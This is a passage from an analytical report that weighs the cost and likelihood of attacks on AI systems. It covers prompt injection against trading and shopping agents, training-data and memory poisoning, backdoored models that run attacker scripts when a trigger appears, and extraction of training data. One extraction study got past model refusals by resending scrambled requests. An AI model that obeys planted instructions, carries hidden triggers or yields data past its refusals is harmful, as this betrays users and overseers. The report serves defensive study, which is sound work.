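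A second breach at Bankr, on 19 May, is harder to classify. The attacker reached 14 wallets and took at least $170,000, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026). Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the link between Grok and Bankr's bot, but the post quoted in that article takes this explanation from the bot's own reply. One victim, Austen Allred, said he saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his account, which Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) takes to suggest stolen private keys. If the keys were stolen, the attacker may not have needed to fool an AI system.

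These cases include one confirmed theft through a deployed agent and one disputed theft. Neither case needed an optimised input, and nor did the planted web pages. The Morse code went slightly beyond plain text, but producing it took no special skill.

Finding no altered images is weaker evidence than finding no computed text. Google searched for known phrases, so its scan could not have found an instruction hidden in a photograph. And if a seller tampers with a product picture so that an agent buys the wrong brand of kettle, the receipt looks ordinary and the user may never learn of the tampering.

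### Cars, drones and cameras

A fooled vehicle can injure people, so attacks on driving software attract a lot of research. *Off the Rails* (2026) computed a separate image pattern for each of four programs that plan a car's route from camera images, then tried each pattern on the other three programs. The patterns had almost no effect on programs with a different design, but partly worked across programs in one family. The researchers added the patterns to every frame digitally, so a real attacker would need access to the camera's data, and someone with that access probably has simpler ways to cause a crash.

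The known hostile acts have been low-tech. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes fraudsters in China who got past a tax system's face check by feeding it animated photographs through a doctored phone camera. People who want to stop a drone can jam its radio link. No case of an attacker using an optimised image against a car or drone has been widely reported.

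### Limiting what an agent can do

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says hidden instructions are not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Developers can still limit the damage without knowing which trick an attacker will use, by narrowing an agent's permissions, isolating it from other data, and asking a person to approve risky actions.

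In the earlier example, 50 agents obeyed the criminal's page and brought in $15,000. If their developers capped payments to new recipients at $20, the same 50 successes would bring in $1,000, just enough to cover the criminal's costs. If users instead had to approve each payment and refused nine in ten of the bad ones, the criminal would collect $1,500 and make $500. With both limits, the criminal would collect $100 and lose $900. The limits reduce the criminal's income by the same amount whether the agents obeyed plain text or an altered image.

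However, the limits have to stay in place. Bankr had once blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies, but the block was missing from a rewritten version, according to *Grok AI của Elon Musk bị hacker lừa tiền bằng mã Morse*. The article lists four checks that might have prevented the theft, including a review of newly granted powers and a list of approved recipients. A stranger may have widened the wallet's permissions by sending it a gift, which would mean Bankr had let outsiders change what the agent was allowed to do.

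Isolation can fail without any attacker. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that in October 2026 a company's Grok Bot posted its chief executive's bank balances and spending in the company's Slack workplace chat, after several agents had shared one cloud computer. Harmless requests can also set off unsafe actions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tested other agents on reworded but harmless instructions that had already caused one agent to behave unsafely. Even the two most robust open agents behaved unsafely at least once in three tries on 35 to 38 percent of these instructions. Tight permissions are therefore useful even to a company that no one is attacking.

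Automatic checks did poorly against the altered product photos. Han and colleagues measured how often the attack still worked and how often the agent still did its ordinary job.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| Image compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Strong random noise on images | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| Detector for injected text | 86.5% | 98.6% |
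| Comparison with independent captions | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Risk check on each proposed action | 91.9% | 100% |

The first row shows 100 percent because the researchers kept only tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it. They also tried giving every item on the page a new random label at each step. On the retail tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from 93.8 to 11.7 percent, but the agents then did only 15.9 percent of their ordinary tasks correctly. Models trained to handle random labels might do better, but nobody yet knows whether the labels would still protect them after that training.

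The risk check made no difference because the attacker wanted the agent to click on a product, which is what shopping agents are meant to do. A human approver would also struggle to spot the attack, because the request would show a real product from a real seller at a plausible price, and the user would not know that the agent had passed over a better one.

Payment caps and approved recipients work best against theft, where the agent does something its user would obviously refuse. They do little to stop an attacker who only wants to influence a choice the agent is allowed to make, such as which product to buy. Each diverted sale may earn a few dollars, so V is small, but one altered photo could reach every shopping agent that uses a related model. If developers restrict payments and email but leave agents free to choose products, dishonest sellers may be among the first to find altered images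 worth making.

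## Poisoning when outsiders can write to training data or memory

Poisoning attackers write something that a model will later learn from or consult, whereas a seller's altered photo works only if a shopping agent sees it while choosing a product. Attackers might use web pages that developers gather for training, shared datasets and model files, user feedback, or the documents and memory that an assistant looks up while answering.

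One change to a popular model can reach everyone who uses it, but the attack's weak point is p, its chance of success. The attacker may wait months to learn whether the poisoned material had any effect and, if it failed, may never find out why.

### Buying part of a dataset

Most earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could insert malicious data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do this and what it would cost.

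Publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. Over time, some of the domains expire. An attacker who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new picture with the old caption.

The researchers examined ten such datasets. At 2023 prices, someone could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of each one for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M's makers took nearly a year to compile its list, so on the day it came out in August 2022, anyone with $1,000 could have bought domains holding 0.1 percent of its images.

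Poisoning can work with far fewer pictures. Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model on the result. Their attempts to make the model misidentify a chosen picture succeeded 60 percent of the time, and their attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

The delay depends on when somebody next downloads the pictures on the list. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. An attacker would know from the same kind of logs that someone had downloaded the pictures, but not what they trained on them.

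Despite the low price, Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match in one dataset was a domain that a speculator was using to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious among several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

Publishers can block the attack by adding a hash, or fingerprint, of each original picture, and six of the datasets now include them. However, checking hashes also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard most of the surviving pictures. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

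### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues also showed how to poison text that volunteers check. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which were taken twice a month for the English edition. The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the site soon afterwards.

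An attacker who edits too early gives the volunteers time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. The share of malicious edits that get in is

A = average over all articles of (1 − q) × b

where q is the chance that someone reverts the edit before the snapshot, and b is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 if it comes after. With the best timing, the researchers estimated A at 6.5 percent for English. In the other languages they studied the median was 8.2 percent, and the highest figure was 25.3 percent.

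The researchers made no edits themselves, and they accept that bans and limits on editing would stop anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia. A patient attacker who wants to poison only a few hundred articles has an easier job. The edits cost almost nothing, and the attacker can check the public snapshots to see whether an edit got in. The researchers estimate that Wikipedia could catch about 90 percent of the edits that editors eventually revert by holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

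### Why 250 documents is different from 0.1 percent

Earlier work on language models had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, for example 0.1 percent. The number of documents they need is then

N = rD / L

where r is the share, D is the number of tokens in the training set, and L is the average number of tokens in a poisoned document. Developers train larger models on more text, so N rises with D and the attack soon looks impractical.

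Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly rises as models get larger. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

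The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed number with a fixed share of 0.1 percent.

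| Training set | Documents needed for 0.1 percent | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens. A smaller experiment supported the general pattern. The researchers continued training an existing model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

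Writing the documents is cheap. A language model could write 420,000 tokens for $10.50 at $25 per million tokens, the Claude price used above to estimate the cost of copying. Getting the documents into a training set is harder, because crawlers miss pages and developers filter out bad text. A page that ends in gibberish is an obvious candidate for removal. If one planted page in 50 survived, the attacker would need to plant 12,500 pages to get 250 into the training set.

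In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could poison training data by writing in public discussion areas on other people's websites. They developed a way to estimate how much of that text survives crawling and cleaning. They conclude that this route is feasible, but they did not document a real campaign.

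After planting the pages, the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, which can easily take many months. Anyone can then test the result for a few cents by typing the trigger into the new model. If nothing happens, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the pages, a filter removed them, or later training erased the effect.

### From gibberish to running code

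Few attackers would gain much from making a model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

A follow-up in October 2026 tested whether a backdoor more useful to attackers would survive a full course of later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to teach the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor was designed to make an agent built on one of these models download a script from the attacker's server and run it when the agent encountered the trigger.

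The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's own computers. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and included a direct statement that the command belonged with the trigger.

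| Model size | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. That measure is relevant to an attacker who can reach many users, but the chance of success in any single use is lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ordinary ability, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

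The result is good evidence that later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The team used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. When they cut this to 2,500, the share of prompts on which the rare string worked fell to 1.4 percent. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, since success rose with model size. But all their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this kind of backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a fixed number would mean 500,000 documents, and a fixed share would mean 50 million. An attacker who could plant 500,000 documents might well be unable to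 plant 50 million.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests when they saw a certain phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. A further round of clean training on people's preferences disabled the backdoor, but a similar round made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but has little bearing on which command belongs with a file path.

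Limits on an agent's permissions help here too, because the agent still has to run the attacker's command.

### Altered model files

An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need a developer to train it on planted text. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units inside the network. The researchers picked neurons that rarely activate and changed them to recognise a trigger and make the model write a command, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The trigger can be a date, so an agent might behave normally until New Year's Day and then download hostile code.

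ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that the technique requires no retraining and that an AI coding agent discovered most of it by itself. Chaos Labs gives its own figure for the time needed in the title of *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. The attacker can test the backdoor on a private copy before anyone else sees it. If the command contacts the attacker's server, the attacker can also see in the server's log when it has worked on a victim.

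The difficult part is getting people to run the altered file. The attacker must break into a company's model storage or publish a copy that strangers will trust. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can each let an attacker run code on a victim's computer.

Defenders can compare a model with the original, since ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the network while Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Without a trusted original, they have to look for signs of tampering. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that gets a model to reveal memorised text, because backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned examples. The tool needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the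 same output. A Lazarus backdoor involves no poisoned examples, so the model would presumably have none to leak.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that the research "warrants preparation" but that talk of sleeper agents goes beyond the evidence. He also pointed out that Microsoft had not published figures for detection, false alarms or costs for its suggestion that AI agents check models for tampering.

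Attackers have put ordinary malware in shared model files. Security companies have found models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, that run hostile code as soon as someone loads them. This is possible because one older file format can store program instructions alongside the model's parameters. The model's answers may be normal, so this isn't poisoning in the sense used in research papers.

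A similar attack in November 2026 shows why malware is the easier route. Someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official agent-building toolkit, which had about 190,000 downloads a month. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the hidden code ran whenever the programming language Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It collected passwords and access keys and sent them out in a single request. The attacker could use them at once, without depending on a model to eventually encounter the right trigger.

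Three security companies caught the malicious versions. Scanners are good at finding hostile code, and newer model formats can't contain any, which might eventually push attackers towards editing the parameters themselves. Editing ten neurons, for example, adds no code for a scanner to find.

### Feedback from users

Many developers also train their systems on users' ratings, corrections and complaints, so anyone with an account can write to some of the training data. Google has reported that spammers tried to skew Gmail's filter from late 2017 by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. This was poisoning in the strict sense, and it required no research skill.

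A spam filter is an unusually good target because it learns from yes-or-no feedback, and the spammer can send a message to their own account to see whether it gets through. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, may discard most feedback or combine it with paid reviewers' judgements. Fake accounts are cheap, but the attacker doesn't know how many they need, and has to wait for the next update before questioning the new model to see whether anything has changed.

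Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. This held for Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for Llama even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the researchers could write complete questions and answers for the model to imitate, which gave them much more control than someone pressing a thumbs-up button has. A contractor who writes training examples for a developer would be better placed than such a user, though Souly and colleagues say that nobody has closely studied how practical it would be to infiltrate a developer this way.

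### Memory and retrieved documents

The fastest way to poison an AI assistant is to change the text it reads when answering, which requires no training. Many assistants search the web or a company's files, copy the relevant passages into the prompt, and answer from those. Many also keep a memory of the user's preferences between conversations. An attacker who can write to those sources or to the memory may change the assistant's answers within seconds.

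Companies are already trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to do this. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source on finance. Some of the prompts came from health and legal businesses, and one came from a security vendor.

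The method costs little because a free software package supplies the code for the buttons. Its promoters advertise it as a way to get more mentions from AI systems. The method takes effect as soon as the user clicks. The company can easily test a button by clicking it and inspecting its own assistant's memory, though it can't see what a stranger's assistant has stored.

Microsoft did not measure how often the prompts worked. Their success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The findings are strong evidence of attempts but do little to show that anyone has received worse advice or spent money because of them.

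Poisoning retrieved documents is almost as easy when an assistant searches the open web. The attacker publishes a page that answers a question few other pages address, waits for a search engine to index it, and asks the assistant that question. To poison a company's internal files, the attacker needs a way to add text to them, such as a shared folder or a support ticket, and may never see the assistant's answers.

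Propagandists have an obvious interest in poisoning chatbots. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish huge numbers of recycled articles but attract few human readers. Researchers suspect that the operators are writing for search engines and chatbots. Chatbots have repeated some of the network's false claims and linked to its pages. A link suggests that the chatbot found the page during a search, so answers with links are better evidence of poisoned retrieval than of poisoned training. A false claim without a link is hard to trace because the model could have learned it from many other sources.

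Whether such cases count as poisoning depends on the definition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes attacks on retrieved documents as well as on training data, so the propaganda sites qualify under its definition. The planted memories are similar, since the assistant also consults them later. But neither changes a model's parameters, so neither shows that anyone has carried out the attacks that Carlini and colleagues or Souly and colleagues studied. Both also take much less skill than those attacks.

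### Who would accept the bargain

Poisoning training data costs little but has a small and unknown chance of success. As an invented example, suppose an attacker spends $5,000 planting documents and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a useful backdoor into a widely used model. A success would have to be worth $5 million for the attacker to break even, and it might take a year. Most criminals would do better to spend the money on malware that earns money within a week.

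An intelligence service could find poisoning more worthwhile, because it can wait, may value access to a rival's computers at far more than $5 million, and could plant several backdoors in the hope that one survives. The file-path trigger would suit it well, because the backdoor could stay inactive everywhere except at the chosen organisation. The service would still have to compare poisoning with bribing an employee or stealing a password, which work sooner and on a target of its choice.

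Protesters don't need to profit from poisoning. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes people who want to spread misleading text to make future models less reliable, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to make their pictures harmful to train on. According to TechRadar, developers' filtering makes it hard to poison a commercial model. That may not discourage someone who mainly wants to stop companies from using their work, since even a failed attempt can make the developer spend more on filtering.

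Propagandists can accept even worse odds, because they are already paying to produce the articles and any effect on chatbots is a bonus. Marketers who target memory get an even better deal. Suppose a company spends $50 to install a button, and 10,000 people click it. If 1 percent of their assistants store the message, and 1 percent of those 100 users later make a purchase that earns the company $100, the button brings in twice what it cost. These figures are also invented, but they show that the tactic can be profitable even if it rarely works. The company also risks little by getting caught, since Microsoft left the companies' names out of its examples.

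## Privacy attacks and the data that would make them worthwhile

Unlike poisoning, which puts new material into an AI system, a privacy attack extracts information about the system's training data. Such an attack can be cheap. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered about three-quarters of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44. But they already had a copy of the book, and anyone else can buy one. A privacy attack is worthwhile only when the training data contains something valuable that the attacker can't get more easily elsewhere.

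### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference relies on a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on. But a low loss proves little by itself, since any model will predict a nursery rhyme better than a doctor's hurried notes. The attacker needs to know what loss to expect from a model that has never seen the record, and the strongest attacks find out by experiment:

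1. The attacker trains many reference models on data similar to the target's, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on the record and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the record and calculates

Λ = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

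where p_in is the height of the first curve at that loss and p_out is the height of the second. If models that trained on the record usually have a loss near 2.0 and the others usually have one near 2.4, a loss of 2.05 points towards membership.

The attacker then sets a threshold for Λ and labels any record above it a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers usually report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent or 0.1 percent, because an attacker who wants to act on the result needs to trust it.

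Even a 1 percent false-positive rate can be too high. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, and the attack detects 10 percent of members. It flags 100 of the 1,000 members, but also 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Only about 9 percent of the flagged records are members, so a blackmailer working from this list would be wrong about most of the people on it. If the false-positive rate were 0.1 percent and the attack still detected 10 percent of members, about half the flagged records would be members.

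### Large models and fine-tuned ones

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran strong membership inference attacks on a much larger scale than anyone before them. They trained over 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary web text. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random example from the training data above a random example that wasn't in it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through a dataset suited to the model's size, the score never reached 0.7.

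In one test, 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack ranked highest were members of the training set. Half of the candidates were members, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only 1 percent of the candidates had been members, members would have made up about 2.4 percent of the records above the same threshold. The attack used 128 reference models for each target, and nobody outside a few companies could afford to train even one model comparable to GPT or Claude.

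The attack becomes easier when a model is trained on the same data repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same data ten times, the attack's score rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own records often make several passes over a small dataset, so their models may reveal more.

Another attack on such models needs much less computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, using only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If fine-tuning has made the right token more likely there, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data. The attacker runs each model once per record and doesn't have to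 train anything.

The table gives the share of training examples that attacks identified at a 1 percent false-positive rate in models fine-tuned on news articles. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, leaked far less than full fine-tuning.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Detection rates on medical text are lower, but still high enough to matter. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports an attack that detected 7 to 17 percent of members in a healthcare dataset and 27 to 54 percent in a set of medical instructions, depending on the model. Such results are less useful to an attacker when few of the candidate records are members. If only 1 percent were members, an attack that detected 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged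 1 percent of the other records would be wrong about half the records it flagged.

To test whether a record was in a model's training data, an attacker must already have the record. Someone who holds a patient's full file learns little from finding that a general hospital's model was trained on it. Membership is worth knowing only when it reveals something the file doesn't, such as an HIV diagnosis when the model was trained only on a clinic's HIV patients.

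### Getting the text itself

In training-data extraction, the attacker prompts a model to reproduce text it has memorised, then checks that the output came from the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a well-known early attack on a commercial chatbot. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions it began producing other text, which the attacker couldn't choose. A small part of this text matched the training data word for word. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the trick made ChatGPT produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

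In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract particular books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent versions of the request with scrambled spelling and word order until one worked. They then kept asking for more. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

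| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised well, yet most attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, though the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025.

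Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it. Such checks matter because a match isn't always evidence that a model memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme case of a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it, which works whether or not the model trained on the passage. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that some text was also easy to extract from models that had never trained on it.

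Fine-tuning can make a chatbot reproduce memorised text that it normally withholds. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, with only Haruki Murakami's novels as training data. The models then reproduced passages from books by more than 30 other authors, although the prompts contained only plot summaries. The headline figure is that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, but it counts every run of five or more matching words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. In the tests on other authors, about 77 percent of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten. Long runs are much better evidence of memorisation, and GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

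### Data that someone might pay for

Businesses fine-tune models on medical notes, legal files and company records, which are harder to buy than novels. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests what an attacker could recover from such models. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on medical and legal questions from Reddit and added conversations containing invented personal details. For each named person, their attack lists the details to which the model assigns the highest probability. For some types of detail, it then lowers the ranking of answers that the model would give for anybody.

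The table shows how often the right answer was among the first 50 guesses when the attacker knew only a patient's name.

| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning clearly leaked some personal details, but not many that a criminal could sell. An email address is often guessable from a name. A date of birth is more useful for fraud, but the attack almost never found it. A real attacker also couldn't tell which of the 50 guesses was right, whereas Ahmed and colleagues could compare their output with the book. The success rate for cities rose to 22.6 percent if the attacker had the whole conversation with only the personal details removed, but that attacker would already know the patient's symptoms.

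Larger models may leak more. When the attacker had a short summary of the patient's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the chance of finding an email address within five guesses by 4.8 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points on one twice the size. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) cites earlier studies that found repeated data is more likely to leak. A customer whose account number recurs in hundreds of support chats is therefore at more risk than one who wrote in once.

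Rare identifiers, such as social security numbers, are the most obvious things to steal because they are useful for fraud and almost impossible to guess. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that recovered one from GPT-2 Small, a very small and old model. The attacker first had to poison the training data, which required write access to it.

Attackers might find a model that predicts patients' medical histories an even more attractive target. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on hospital records that list each diagnosis, drug or test result as a code. They removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition and counted how often the model still predicted it. The model flagged no one when given only demographic details such as age and sex. When given a patient's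 first 50 codes, it identified 11 percent of those with a sensitive mental health diagnosis, and 72 percent of the patients it flagged had one.

Some of those predictions were ordinary medical reasoning. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls, and the researchers marked that case for further testing. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same difficulty, since an accurate continuation may reflect common patterns of care rather than memorisation. In either case, someone who knows 50 entries in a patient's history probably already has access to the hospital's records.

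### Easier ways to get the same records

A thief who breaks into a clinic's database gets complete records and knows that they are real. Suppose the clinic has 20,000 patients and has fine-tuned a model that leaks as much as Furukawa and Oprea's. An attacker who knew every patient's name and made five guesses for each would get 100,000 email addresses, about 930 of them correct. About 510 would have been correct without the clinic's data, so the attack gains roughly 420 addresses and no diagnoses.

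An assistant that can look up patients' files is a better target than a model trained on them. If hidden instructions make the assistant send an attacker a file, that file will be complete and up to date. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, exposed data this way, and an attacker could exploit it without knowing what the model had memorised.

Attacking a model makes more sense when the model is shared more widely, or kept longer, than its training data. A hospital might publish a fine-tuned model, license it to an app maker, or keep using it after deleting the records it was trained on. An attacker who downloads the model can test it in private and see the probability of every token. The attacks by Ilić and colleagues and by Furukawa and Oprea both need these probabilities, which many chat products hide. The database may be well defended or already deleted, which would leave the model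 as the easiest way to get whatever it has memorised.

### Lawsuits over training data

Copyright owners already have a use for these attacks. An author who sues an AI company has the book and wants evidence of what the company did with it. Extracted text may therefore be very valuable in court, even if a thief would have no use for it.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the law as it stood in January 2026. Two American judges had found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could produce substantial copies of their work. A German court had ruled against OpenAI, finding that a model's output and the text memorised inside it can both be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal. Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine recent fair-use rulings, because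 the courts relied on companies having adequate measures to stop models from reproducing books.

Membership inference is weaker evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that an accuser must show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the work. Nobody outside the company can measure this, since they don't know what was in the training data and can't retrain the model without the work. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024), which concerns image generators, adds that proof of copying requires similar output, which a yes-or-no test doesn't provide. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that existing tests mostly respond to wording, so a company could defeat them by paraphrasing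 its training data.

Zhang and colleagues consider both extraction and tests on text that the owner has marked in advance to be sound evidence that a model was trained on that text. For example, a publisher could choose one of 1,000 equally plausible random strings and hide it in an article. A model that wasn't trained on the article would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that string the highest probability of the 1,000.

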